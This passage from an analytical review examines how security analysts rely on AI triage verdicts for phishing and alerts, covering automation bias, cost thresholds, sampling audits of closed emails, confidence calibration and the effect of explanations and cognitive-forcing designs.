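The units in the paper's table of times are inconsistent. The table lists informed analysts as taking 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 seconds per harmless email and 50.5 seconds per email overall, but an average cannot be larger than both of its parts. The numbers fit if the first two are minutes per email and the third is minutes for the whole queue, since 5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50. On that reading, informed analysts spent about 50 minutes on the queue and controls about 57, a statistically insignificant difference. However, the informed analysts divided their time differently, spending 53% longer on each malicious email.

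### What the analysts missed

The paper's most useful results show how often analysts agreed with the agent when it was right and when it was wrong. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts reach the same answer as the agent on their own.

| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Informed group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
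| Wrong "malicious" | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Correct "safe" | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Wrong "safe" | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The "malicious" verdicts made no measurable difference, and the wrong ones misled both groups about equally. The "safe" verdicts led informed analysts to raise far fewer false alarms, but also to miss far more of the attacks that the agent had cleared.

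The last row is based on a single email per person. About 26 of the 56 informed analysts missed their planted attack, compared with 9 of the 52 controls. The gap of 29 points is very unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. Some of the gap may also come from the order of the emails. The informed group saw its planted attack among 19 harmless emails, after the flagged ones, while the controls saw theirs anywhere in a mixed queue. Wolfe and colleagues' luggage experiment showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a long run of harmless emails might have dulled the informed group's attention regardless of the verdicts. Comparing the informed group with the group that saw the same order without verdicts would separate the two effects, but Bono makes that comparison only for productivity.

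The planted misses were also emails that the agent had recognised as malicious. The attacks that really get past it are probably better disguised, so people may also find them harder to spot. Both groups might then catch fewer real misses than planted ones.

### Was the deference a bias?

The informed analysts seem to show automation bias, but they also had good reasons to defer.

Bono had told participants that 95% of "safe" verdicts were correct, so before they opened such an email, the odds that it was malicious were 1 to 19. His scoring penalised a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm, which puts the threshold from the first section at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. To reach that threshold, the evidence in the email had to favour "malicious" by 19/4, or 4.75 to 1.

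An analyst's own judgement was rarely that strong. The controls called 83% of the planted misses malicious, but also 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, so a typical analyst's suspicion favoured "malicious" by only about 2.4 to 1 (0.83/0.35). Among the 20 "safe" emails, an analyst working alone would suspect about 7.5 on average and be right about 11% of those (0.83/7.5). An analyst who knew this would have overruled the agent only on unusually strong evidence.

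The informed analysts partly did that. Compared with the controls, their false alarms on "safe" emails fell by 60% and their catches by 35%, so they mostly gave up their weaker suspicions. Both would have fallen in the same proportion if they had copied the agent a fixed share of the time, whatever the email looked like. When they did overrule the agent, their judgement favoured "malicious" by about 3.9 to 1, which is better than the controls' 2.4 but still short of 4.75, so they lost points on average by overruling it.

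The scores for the 20 "safe" emails confirm this:

- Informed analysts: 19 × 0.86 × 1 + 1 × 0.54 × 4 = about 18.5 points
- Controls: 19 × 0.65 × 1 + 1 × 0.83 × 4 = about 15.7 points
- Accepting every "safe" verdict: 19 × 1 = 19 points

Accepting every verdict would also have been much faster, and Bono paid for speed.

Over-reliance is usually defined as following wrong advice, and by that definition all of the 46% over-relied. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions, because it confuses how often a person follows the AI with how well that person can tell good advice from bad. They look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. Applying their method in full requires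 each analyst's verdict from before they saw the agent's, which Bono did not collect. If the control group stands in for those missing verdicts, the informed analysts deferred slightly too little on the "safe" emails.

The informed analysts under-relied more clearly on the "malicious" verdicts. At 80% accuracy, the odds that a flagged email was malicious were 4 to 1, and overruling the agent would have required evidence favouring "harmless" by 16 to 1. The informed analysts still rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts. Bono takes their independence as evidence that they were not "rubber-stamping" the agent, but under his own scoring they averaged about 14.5 points on the five flagged emails, and accepting all five verdicts would have earned 16. Over the whole queue, the agent alone would have scored 35 out of 40 points, compared with about 33 for the informed analysts and 29 for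 the controls.

Neither bias nor careful calculation fully explains why "safe" verdicts changed the analysts' answers and "malicious" verdicts did not. One plausible reason is that people, like the language models that Liu and Gao tested, search less after an all-clear than after an alarm. An experiment could separate bias from calculation by varying the agent's stated accuracy or the points awarded. If analysts were told that only 80% of the agent's "safe" verdicts were correct, or that catching an attack earned 20 points, those who were calculating would overrule it more often, while those with a fixed habit of deferring would not.

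### Should a team close "safe" emails unread?

Bono argues that analysts tend to agree with "safe" verdicts, so making them read those emails takes time and adds little protection. When he ran the experiment, the product already closed such emails automatically. Closing them is the better choice under his scoring, because accepting every verdict earns 19 points and informed review earns 18.5. That result depends on counting a missed attack as only four times as bad as a false alarm.

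Suppose one missed attack is as harmful as c false alarms. Over the 20 "safe" emails, the harm from closing everything is c, because one attack gets through. The expected harm from informed review is 2.66 + 0.46c, for 2.66 false alarms and a 46% chance of missing the attack. For uninformed review, by analysts who do not see the verdicts, it is 6.65 + 0.17c.

| Cost of a missed attack, in false alarms | Close all unread | Informed review | Uninformed review |
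|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| 99 | 99.0 | 48.2 | 23.5 |

Closing everything is cheapest when c is below about 5, informed review when c is between about 5 and 14, and uninformed review when c is above about 14. The last row uses the cost ratio from the worked example in the first section.

The cost ratio of 14 is uncertain because it depends on the 29-point gap, which is itself uncertain. Across the gap's range, the ratio would run from about 9 to about 32. It also rises when attacks are rarer. If 12% of emails were malicious, which is Microsoft's live rate, about one in 37 of the emails the same agent marked "safe" would be an attack, and uninformed review would become the cheapest option at a cost ratio of about 26.

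The harm from a missed phishing email varies widely. Employees who report an email already suspect it, which limits the harm, but a reply calling it safe may persuade them to click. Colleagues may have received the same email and not reported it. If one stolen password can let an attacker into the company's network, a ratio of four seems much too low.

The table leaves out the time spent reading the "safe" emails. If the times are in minutes, informed analysts would need a little over an hour of reading to find one attack among those emails, and uninformed analysts a little under an hour. Finding one among the flagged emails took about four minutes, so Bono is right that flagged emails should come first. But informed analysts who also read the "safe" emails would catch about 81% of all attacks, compared with 70% if the agent closes those emails, and that difference isn't negligible.

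*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) independently supports automating some of these decisions. In its online experiment, people judged whether statements were true or false. The most accurate policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overrated their own information. This matches what the analysts did with "malicious" verdicts.

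The fact-checking result only partly supports Bono's recommendation. The policy that Agarwal and colleagues tested closes a case only when the AI is confident, while the phishing agent closes every email it calls safe. They also measured the share of correct answers, which counts both kinds of error equally. With that weighting, closing everything would also score best in the phishing experiment.

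### Checking a sample with the verdict hidden

Bono considers either closing the "safe" emails unread or showing them to analysts with the agent's verdict. In his control group, analysts who did not know the verdict caught 83% of the planted misses. This suggests a third option, in which a team could let the agent close most "safe" emails and give analysts a random sample with the verdict and explanation removed. A small sample would stop few attacks directly, so its main purpose would be to measure how many the agent misses.

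Analysts who see only flagged emails can measure the agent's precision but not its recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this for filters in general in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. However many of the selected items a team checks, the results put no useful limit on how many relevant items the filter has left out. For a team that closes "safe" emails unread, the only systematic way to find out what the agent missed is to sample those emails. The paper also proves that no auditing method can get by with a much smaller sample than simple random sampling needs. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the number of excluded items divided by the number of misses the team wants to rule out.

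Suppose the agent closes 9,000 emails in a month. If an expert checks a random 300 and finds no attacks, the team can be 95% confident that the agent missed fewer than about 90. At the control group's pace of 2.4 minutes per email, the check takes 12 hours. Ruling out 20 or more misses with the same confidence would mean checking about 1,250 emails, which takes 50 hours.

Lawyers already use this method. In large lawsuits, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and software often decides which ones nobody needs to read. In January 2018, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois told parties that used such software to check a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that they had judged relevant, 500 that a person had judged irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded (*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, 2018). An expert then reviewed all 3,000 in one mixed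 set, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had classified it.

Mixing "safe" and flagged emails matters for phishing too, because a reviewer who knows that every email in the sample was judged "safe" still knows each verdict. Adding flagged emails hides the verdicts and makes attacks common enough in the sample to keep the reviewer alert.

The court's formula for recall scales each sample up to the size of its group. Suppose the agent also flags 1,000 emails that month, of which 800 are malicious, and the expert finds six attacks among the 300 closed emails sampled. That is 2%, which suggests 180 missed attacks among the 9,000 closed emails. Estimated recall is then 800/(800 + 180), or 82%. With only six attacks in the sample, the true figure could be from about 67% to 92%. The court treated an estimate of 70 to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it also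 required the parties to consider how important the missed documents were. A security team should do the same, because one targeted attack on the finance department may matter more than 50 crude scams.

The reviewers must also be more accurate than Bono's controls, who called 35% of the emails that the agent had correctly cleared malicious. In a sample of 300 emails with six real attacks, analysts like them would flag about 108, of which only five would be real attacks, so an estimate based on their answers alone would be useless. A team could have ordinary analysts read the sample first and then have a specialist examine the emails they flag. The specialist would read about a third of the sample, and the estimate would still miss the attacks that the analysts overlooked.

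If the agent gives each email a score, the team can also use the sample to decide how many emails to close without review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a method in which experts judge a sample of an AI system's outputs before anyone relies on it. The method tests several cut-off scores and approves one only if the sample shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate among unreviewed outputs is below a set limit. In a test on questions about financial reports, the limit was 5%. As the experts judged more answers, the share that could be released unreviewed rose from 2.5% to 24%, with an error rate of around 1.2%. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

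Bono's agent closed 80% of its queue. The tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly, but a security team could work in the same order as Cho and Sun, who collect the evidence first and then use it to decide how much the system may do alone. Their guarantee assumes that the AI system stays fixed and that new cases resemble the sampled ones. Phishing attackers change their methods, especially if they learn what the agent lets through, so the team would have to keep sampling.

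### Studies without planted errors

The best-known benchmark of AI help for SOC analysts reports larger gains in accuracy and no sign of over-reliance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested an AI investigation tool made by Dropzone AI, one of its corporate members. According to the association's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), it randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the tool in July and August 2025, and Dropzone supported the project but had no influence on its content. Each participant investigated two alerts, one about access to files in Amazon's cloud storage and the other about failed logins to a Microsoft account system. Participants with the tool finished these 45% and 61% faster.

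They were also "22–29% more accurate", meaning percentage points. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives 97% against 68% for the storage alert and 85% against 63% for the logins. The press release gives the two gains in the opposite order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives the same scores for people with the tool but 86% and 81% for those without it, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's own figures are safer to use because they match its headline claim, but the discrepancy is large.

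Accuracy here meant correctly judging whether an alert needed further action. The study covered only alerts for which, in the report's words, "humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". The published accounts mention no case in which the researchers made the tool give wrong advice. The benchmark therefore shows that analysts do better with a tool that is mostly right. An analyst who accepted all the tool's advice would also have done well, just as accepting every verdict would have beaten the informed analysts in Bono's experiment.

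The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, so it can't show whether they would have noticed an error by the tool. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, but people without the tool were right about two-thirds of the time, by the alliance's figures, and people with it about nine times in ten. Virtualization Review nevertheless interprets the confidence ratings as a sign that participants did not over-rely on the tool.

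Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied mistakes that the AI made by itself. They recruited 58 people who were not security analysts; 34 judged emails and 24 looked for intrusions in network records. Each person did half of the cases alone and half with an AI assistant. The assistant was Llama2-7B, a small language model from Meta, for the emails and OpenAI's GPT-4 for the network records. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

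| Task | Measure | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing | Recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion | Precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion | Recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

In each task, people using the model scored higher on F1, which combines precision and recall, than either people or the model alone. In Bono's experiment, by contrast, the informed analysts scored lower than the agent would have alone. The improvement on intrusions may partly reflect practice, because everyone did the unaided cases first. The samples were also very small, at six emails or four network records per person.

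The phishing model gave wrong answers 9% of the time and the intrusion model 13%. In eight cases across the two tasks, a person who had been right switched to the model's wrong answer. In 28 cases, a person who had been wrong switched to the model's correct answer, and in 14 a person stayed wrong despite correct advice, so people who started out wrong took correct advice two-thirds of the time. Ignoring correct advice was a more common failure than switching to a wrong answer. These counts leave out people who were right and resisted a wrong answer, so the share of wrong advice that people accepted cannot be calculated from them.

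Five of the eight harmful switches were in the intrusion task, although it had fewer participants and fewer cases. Working alone on that task, the model had missed half of the intrusions and raised no false alarms, so its wrong advice was probably mostly false reassurance, as in Bono's planted misses. The task was also harder and less familiar, which could equally explain why people gave up correct answers. In the phishing task, the odds that people would take the model's advice were almost five times higher when it gave a definite answer.

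## What wording, confidence scores and explanations do to an analyst's judgement

The way a tool words its advice also affects how readily people accept it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied this by tracking how trust changed as participants in a simulated SOC triaged a sequence of alerts with advice from an AI tool. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others borderline or deliberately misleading. Each recommendation came with a short explanation. Like many SOC products, the interface signalled confidence through wording and visual emphasis instead of percentages.

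Two patterns dominated. Some participants accepted more and more of the tool's recommendations as the session went on. They decided faster, checked less and often called their later decisions "obvious" or "straightforward". Others came to distrust the tool after it misled them early in the session, and kept checking and overriding it even when its later recommendations were correct. Both patterns tended to last once established, and a serious failure was more likely to change them than a gradual improvement in the tool's accuracy.

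Participants accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when justifying their decisions. Assertive wording could persuade even sceptical participants, and a run of confident recommendations sped up the shift towards automatic acceptance. Cautious phrasing confirmed the doubts of those who already distrusted the tool.

The evidence for all this is thin. The paper gives no sample size, acceptance rates for the two kinds of wording or statistical tests, and not all the participants were professional analysts. Everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same advice, so an early error cannot by itself explain why only some people became resistant. Perhaps only some of them noticed it. Measuring the effect of timing would require randomly assigning participants to see the same error early or late.

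The finding does agree with the older experiments in Lee and See's review, in which trust stayed low after unreliable automation improved. Such lasting distrust is hard to justify if the analyst learns when the tool was right. Suppose a tool with constant reliability makes one mistake in 20 recommendations. Its record is the same whether the mistake comes first or last, so the analyst should end up trusting it equally in both cases. If the tool is improving, an early mistake should count for less than a late one. But Malamas and Koutras describe no feedback on which recommendations were correct, and without it, continued checking may be sensible. They regard both patterns as reasonable ways to cope with uncertainty and workload.

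Hedged wording helps an analyst only if it appears more often on wrong verdicts than on right ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people rely less on a language model's answers. If a tool hedged every verdict, analysts would accept less of its good advice as well as less of its bad advice. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes research with roughly that result. Marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their choice of what to accept.

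Some designers try to tie a tool's expressed confidence to its evidence. The triage agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is instructed to base its confidence on how well the evidence supports the verdict, not on how persuasive the arguments were. The stated reason is that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. The agent is also told that failing to find related threats is not enough to call an alert harmless. Such instructions cannot guarantee that the confidence scores are right, so someone has to compare the scores with what the alerts turned out to be.

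### How to check a confidence score

If a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, about 30% of the alerts it rates as 30% likely to be attacks will be attacks. The usual check is a reliability curve. An evaluator takes alerts that the model was not trained on and that are already known to be attacks or false alarms, then groups them by score. Each group's average score is plotted on the horizontal axis and its share of real attacks on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model produces a diagonal line. Points above the diagonal mean that the scores understate the chance of an attack, and points below it mean that they overstate it.

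Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, use the standard formula, which for alerts becomes

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − sᵢ|

Here N is the number of alerts, nᵢ is the number in group i, aᵢ is the share of that group that are attacks, and sᵢ is the group's average score. Evaluators commonly divide the scores into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. Suppose 1,000 alerts fall into two groups. The first has 900 alerts with an average score of 5%, and 9% of them are attacks. The second has 100 alerts with an average score of 80%, and 60% of them are attacks. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.056.

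A low ECE does not make a score useful. If 2% of all alerts are real, a model that gives every alert a score of 2% has an ECE of zero and no value for triage. The Brier score also reflects how well a model separates attacks from harmless alerts. It is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless alert. The model that always gives 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0196, and a useful model should get a lower one on the same alerts.

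With language models, it also matters how the confidence score is produced. A developer can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, ask the model for a percentage, or generate the answer many times and count how often the results agree. Siddiq and colleagues compared such methods on 36,000 pieces of code that three models had written for security-critical tasks. Overconfidence was common, and calibration was worse when the models had to write code for large existing projects instead of short self-contained programs. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind current systems, so the size of the errors may be out of date. The difference between settings is still a reason for a SOC not to assume that a vendor's calibration results will hold on its own network.

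Teams can often correct a model's scores without retraining it. They take a set of labelled cases and fit a function that converts the old scores into better ones. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve,

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × z + b))

where z is the model's raw score, and a and b are the values that best match the known outcomes. Temperature scaling divides z by a single number, T, before converting it to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, which helps an overconfident model. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can rise or stay level but never fall. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. None of these methods normally moves one alert above another in the ranking, so they cannot rescue a model that scores attacks lower than harmless events.

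They also fail when there are too few labelled cases. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) reports an attempt to correct the scores of a system that looks for malware in memory snapshots, with only eight cases available for fitting T. The search for the best value reached its upper limit of 20, and the ECE afterwards was 0.505, even when measured on the same eight cases. The paper presents this as a failure and concludes that the probabilities carry no usable information about confidence.

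### When a small error changes the decision

A score can be only a few percentage points off and still lead a careful analyst to close the wrong alerts. Suppose a missed attack costs 50 times as much as a needless check. By the cost rule from the first section, an alert is worth checking if its chance of being real is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. If a model gives 1,000 alerts a score of 1% but 4% of them are attacks, an analyst who trusts the score and follows the rule will close them all and miss 40 attacks.

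| | If the 1% score is right | If 4% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the 1,000 alerts | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of closing them all | 500 | 2,000 |
| Cost of checking them all | 990 | 960 |

Losses here are measured in needless checks. An analyst who believes the score will close all 1,000 alerts, which would cause the smaller loss if the score were right. Because the score is wrong, closing them causes more than twice the loss of checking them. A course on automation bias would not prevent this mistake, because the analyst has reasoned correctly from a wrong number.

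This error would barely raise the ECE, which would be only 0.03 even if every alert had it. A model that scored alerts at 60% when they had a 90% chance of being real would have an ECE of 0.30, but its error would not change any decisions, because 60% and 90% are both far above 2%.

Ten groups of equal width can hide the error altogether, because every score below 10% falls into the same group. If another 1,000 alerts have a score of 7% and 4% of them are attacks, the group's average score and its share of attacks are both 4%. The two errors cancel out and the group adds nothing to the ECE, but the analyst still closes the first 1,000 alerts. A SOC should therefore measure calibration in narrow groups around the threshold it uses, which takes a few hundred checks. Among 300 alerts with a score of 1%, a team would expect to find three attacks if the score is right and 12 if the true rate is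 4%. The team would normally close these alerts, so it would have to set aside time to investigate them.

### Showing the threshold along with the score

An analyst who sees "4%" may correctly read it as "probably harmless", but that is the wrong basis for a decision when the threshold is 2%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display that combines a corrected probability, a rough label for uncertainty and a recommendation based on the consequences of the two kinds of error.

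They tested the idea by simulation on a public collection of network traffic. They treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for escalating an alert at about 9%. With the simpler of two models, escalating every alert with an uncorrected score of at least 50% missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. Escalating every alert with a corrected score of at least 9% missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms. With each missed attack counted as ten false alarms, the total fell from 249,889 to 43,256. The second model's total fell even more steeply.

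This result shows how much the threshold matters, but is weak evidence about trust or calibration. Chowdhury and Tanvir changed the threshold and corrected the scores at the same time, and never tried the 9% threshold on uncorrected scores. Moving the threshold probably produced much of the gain. A third condition, which raised it to 70% without correcting the scores, increased the simpler model's misses to 32,490. Their safety rule for uncertain alerts had no effect, because it escalates alerts with corrected scores between 45% and 55%, all of which are already above the 9% threshold.

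No one was shown the proposed display. The 70% condition represents analysts who are assumed to act only when a tool seems very confident. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed, but not yet run, a study in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts with three different displays. There is therefore no evidence yet that analysts who see a 2% or 9% threshold will follow it.

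### The argument that explanations calibrate trust

A score tells an analyst how often verdicts of a certain kind are right. An explanation is supposed to help with the single case. The argument runs as follows:

- Analysts read the explanation.
- Explanations of wrong verdicts differ from explanations of right ones.
- Analysts can spot the difference without redoing the investigation.
- They then reject more of the wrong verdicts and still accept the right ones.

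If any of these steps fails, an explanation may still make people trust a tool more, but the extra trust will not depend on how trustworthy the tool is.

Analysts do not always read explanations. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes adding an explanation tool to the working systems of an 11-person security team. A model was already classifying files as malicious or harmless, and the new tool listed the ten features that most influenced each verdict. Over 79 days, the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the older, cruder explanation for two of the nine alerts promoted before the tool was added, and the new one for two of the eight promoted afterwards.

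The tool was in a separate program, behind a menu, and some analysts had missed the training session. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that their basic assumption had been wrong. The analysts had the suspicious file itself and several other sources of information, so working out why one detector had reached its verdict was not an efficient use of their time. They also seemed to trust the model already, agreeing with 15 of its 16 definite verdicts across the 17 cases. The researchers saw no improvement in decisions, but they had too few cases to detect a modest one, and they had recorded agreement with the model rather than accuracy. The people who maintained the model were more interested in the explanations than the analysts were.

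### Do explanations inform or persuade?

Explanations of wrong verdicts can look just like explanations of right ones, as those Bono planted in the phishing experiment did. A language model can also write a fluent defence of a wrong answer.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such text helps people who cannot check the answer themselves. They showed high-school graduates eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers, and everyone earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy and recall that the paper reports.

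| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that traces helped people judge answers, although the researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Seeing a trace raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by two. People who saw a trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides. But only the two-sided arguments noticeably reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%. That would make them the better choice in security if accepting a wrong all-clear is worse than rejecting a correct one. Each rate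 comes from at most 100 judgements, so the drop could be due to chance.

Other experiments give clearer examples of persuasion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable. In the first of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%.

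Cohen and colleagues also found a task on which explanations worked very well. They gave 80 people verbal logic questions from the US law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5% right, better than the AI alone. With explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, up from 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its errors, up from 27.5%. If the explanations had simply persuaded people to agree with the AI, people would have corrected fewer of its errors.

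In a separate study of the visual puzzles, with 20 people per group, those who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The probabilities did not help on the logic questions, where people who saw them got 47% right.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that some explanations take more effort to check than others. A reader can compare a written argument with the wording of a logic question, sentence by sentence, but a written account of a visual pattern is harder to test. In support, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task.

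### What security staff do with explanations, and what they want

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in a mock-up of an AI assistant for SOCs. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each triaged 16 alerts, four with each style, in an order that varied between participants. One style showed confidence as a bar, and another gave two or three sentences of reasons. The "what if" style showed which change in the facts would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. The combined style showed the confidence bar and let the analyst open the written reasons.

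| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust rating (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The combined style led to significantly more correct decisions than the confidence bar or the written reasons alone. The "what if" style was about as accurate but took the most effort. Written reasons were the quickest to use, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

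These results do not show that any of the styles calibrated trust. Rajhans labels the trust rating "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the tool, so a higher score could equally mean over-trust. People's trust and accuracy rose together across the four styles, but that would also happen if people simply accepted more advice from an assistant that was usually right. The paper reports neither the assistant's accuracy nor separate acceptance rates for its right and wrong advice. The study also had no group without explanations. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and describes the design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

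In a larger study, *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 about what they wanted from explanations. During triage, most wanted a short summary, the main signs of an attack and the next steps, and had little use for charts of how much each feature had contributed to the tool's output. They trusted explanations more when these referred to their own organisation, such as a user's normal working hours or a similar past incident. Senior analysts wanted more technical detail than junior ones. Too little explanation made people uneasy about acting, and too much made them doubt the tool or ignore the explanation. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate this with a curve in which trust rises and then falls as detail increases. They produced the curve by converting interview statements into scores, so it does not measure anyone's decisions.

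Participants were also willing to accept a less accurate tool if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This can lead to better decisions. Suppose one tool is right 90% of the time and explains nothing, so its users accept every verdict. Another is right 80% of the time, but its explanations lead users to reject 15 of the 20 wrong verdicts in every hundred, along with four of the 80 right ones. They make 76 + 15 = 91 correct decisions, one more than users of the first tool. If the explanations only sound convincing, users accept every verdict and make 80 correct decisions. Researchers cannot tell from interviews which of these results a given tool would produce, because analysts would find the explanations relevant in both cases.

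### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people do not think about explanations, a designer can try to make them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request. Other participants either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain, or worked without AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

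| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups chose the correct ingredient more than three times as often as people with an immediate explanation, though still much less often than people with no AI. Over-reliance fell by less, with people in the forcing groups following the AI's wrong choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those with an immediate explanation. About a quarter of answers in both cases were some other wrong ingredient. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all questions, because the gains when the AI was wrong roughly cancelled out the losses when it was right. It follows from the figures that when the AI was right, people with an immediate explanation chose the correct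 ingredient about 72% of the time and people in the forcing groups about 67%. In a SOC, that trade-off could still be worthwhile for "safe" verdicts, where following a wrong one does far more harm than doubting a right one.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants making psychiatric risk decisions, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations.

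When the AI was wrong, participants tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that too much friction can overload people and lower their performance. A SOC that chooses whichever tool its analysts say they prefer or trust most could therefore pick the one that leads them to miss the most of the AI's errors.

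The larger obstacle is time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 alerts adds 100 minutes to a shift. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes much longer, because the analyst has to investigate every alert as if there were no tool. Bono's control group took 2.4 minutes per email. At that rate, 200 decisions would take eight hours, and the AI would save no work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Requiring a first verdict on 20 of the 200 alerts, such as "safe" verdicts on important servers or scores close to the threshold, would take 48 minutes. It would also record what analysts thought before they saw the advice, which a team needs to know to tell whether they relied on the AI or had already reached the same verdict.

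## Evidence an analyst can check: an AI assistant in a university security team

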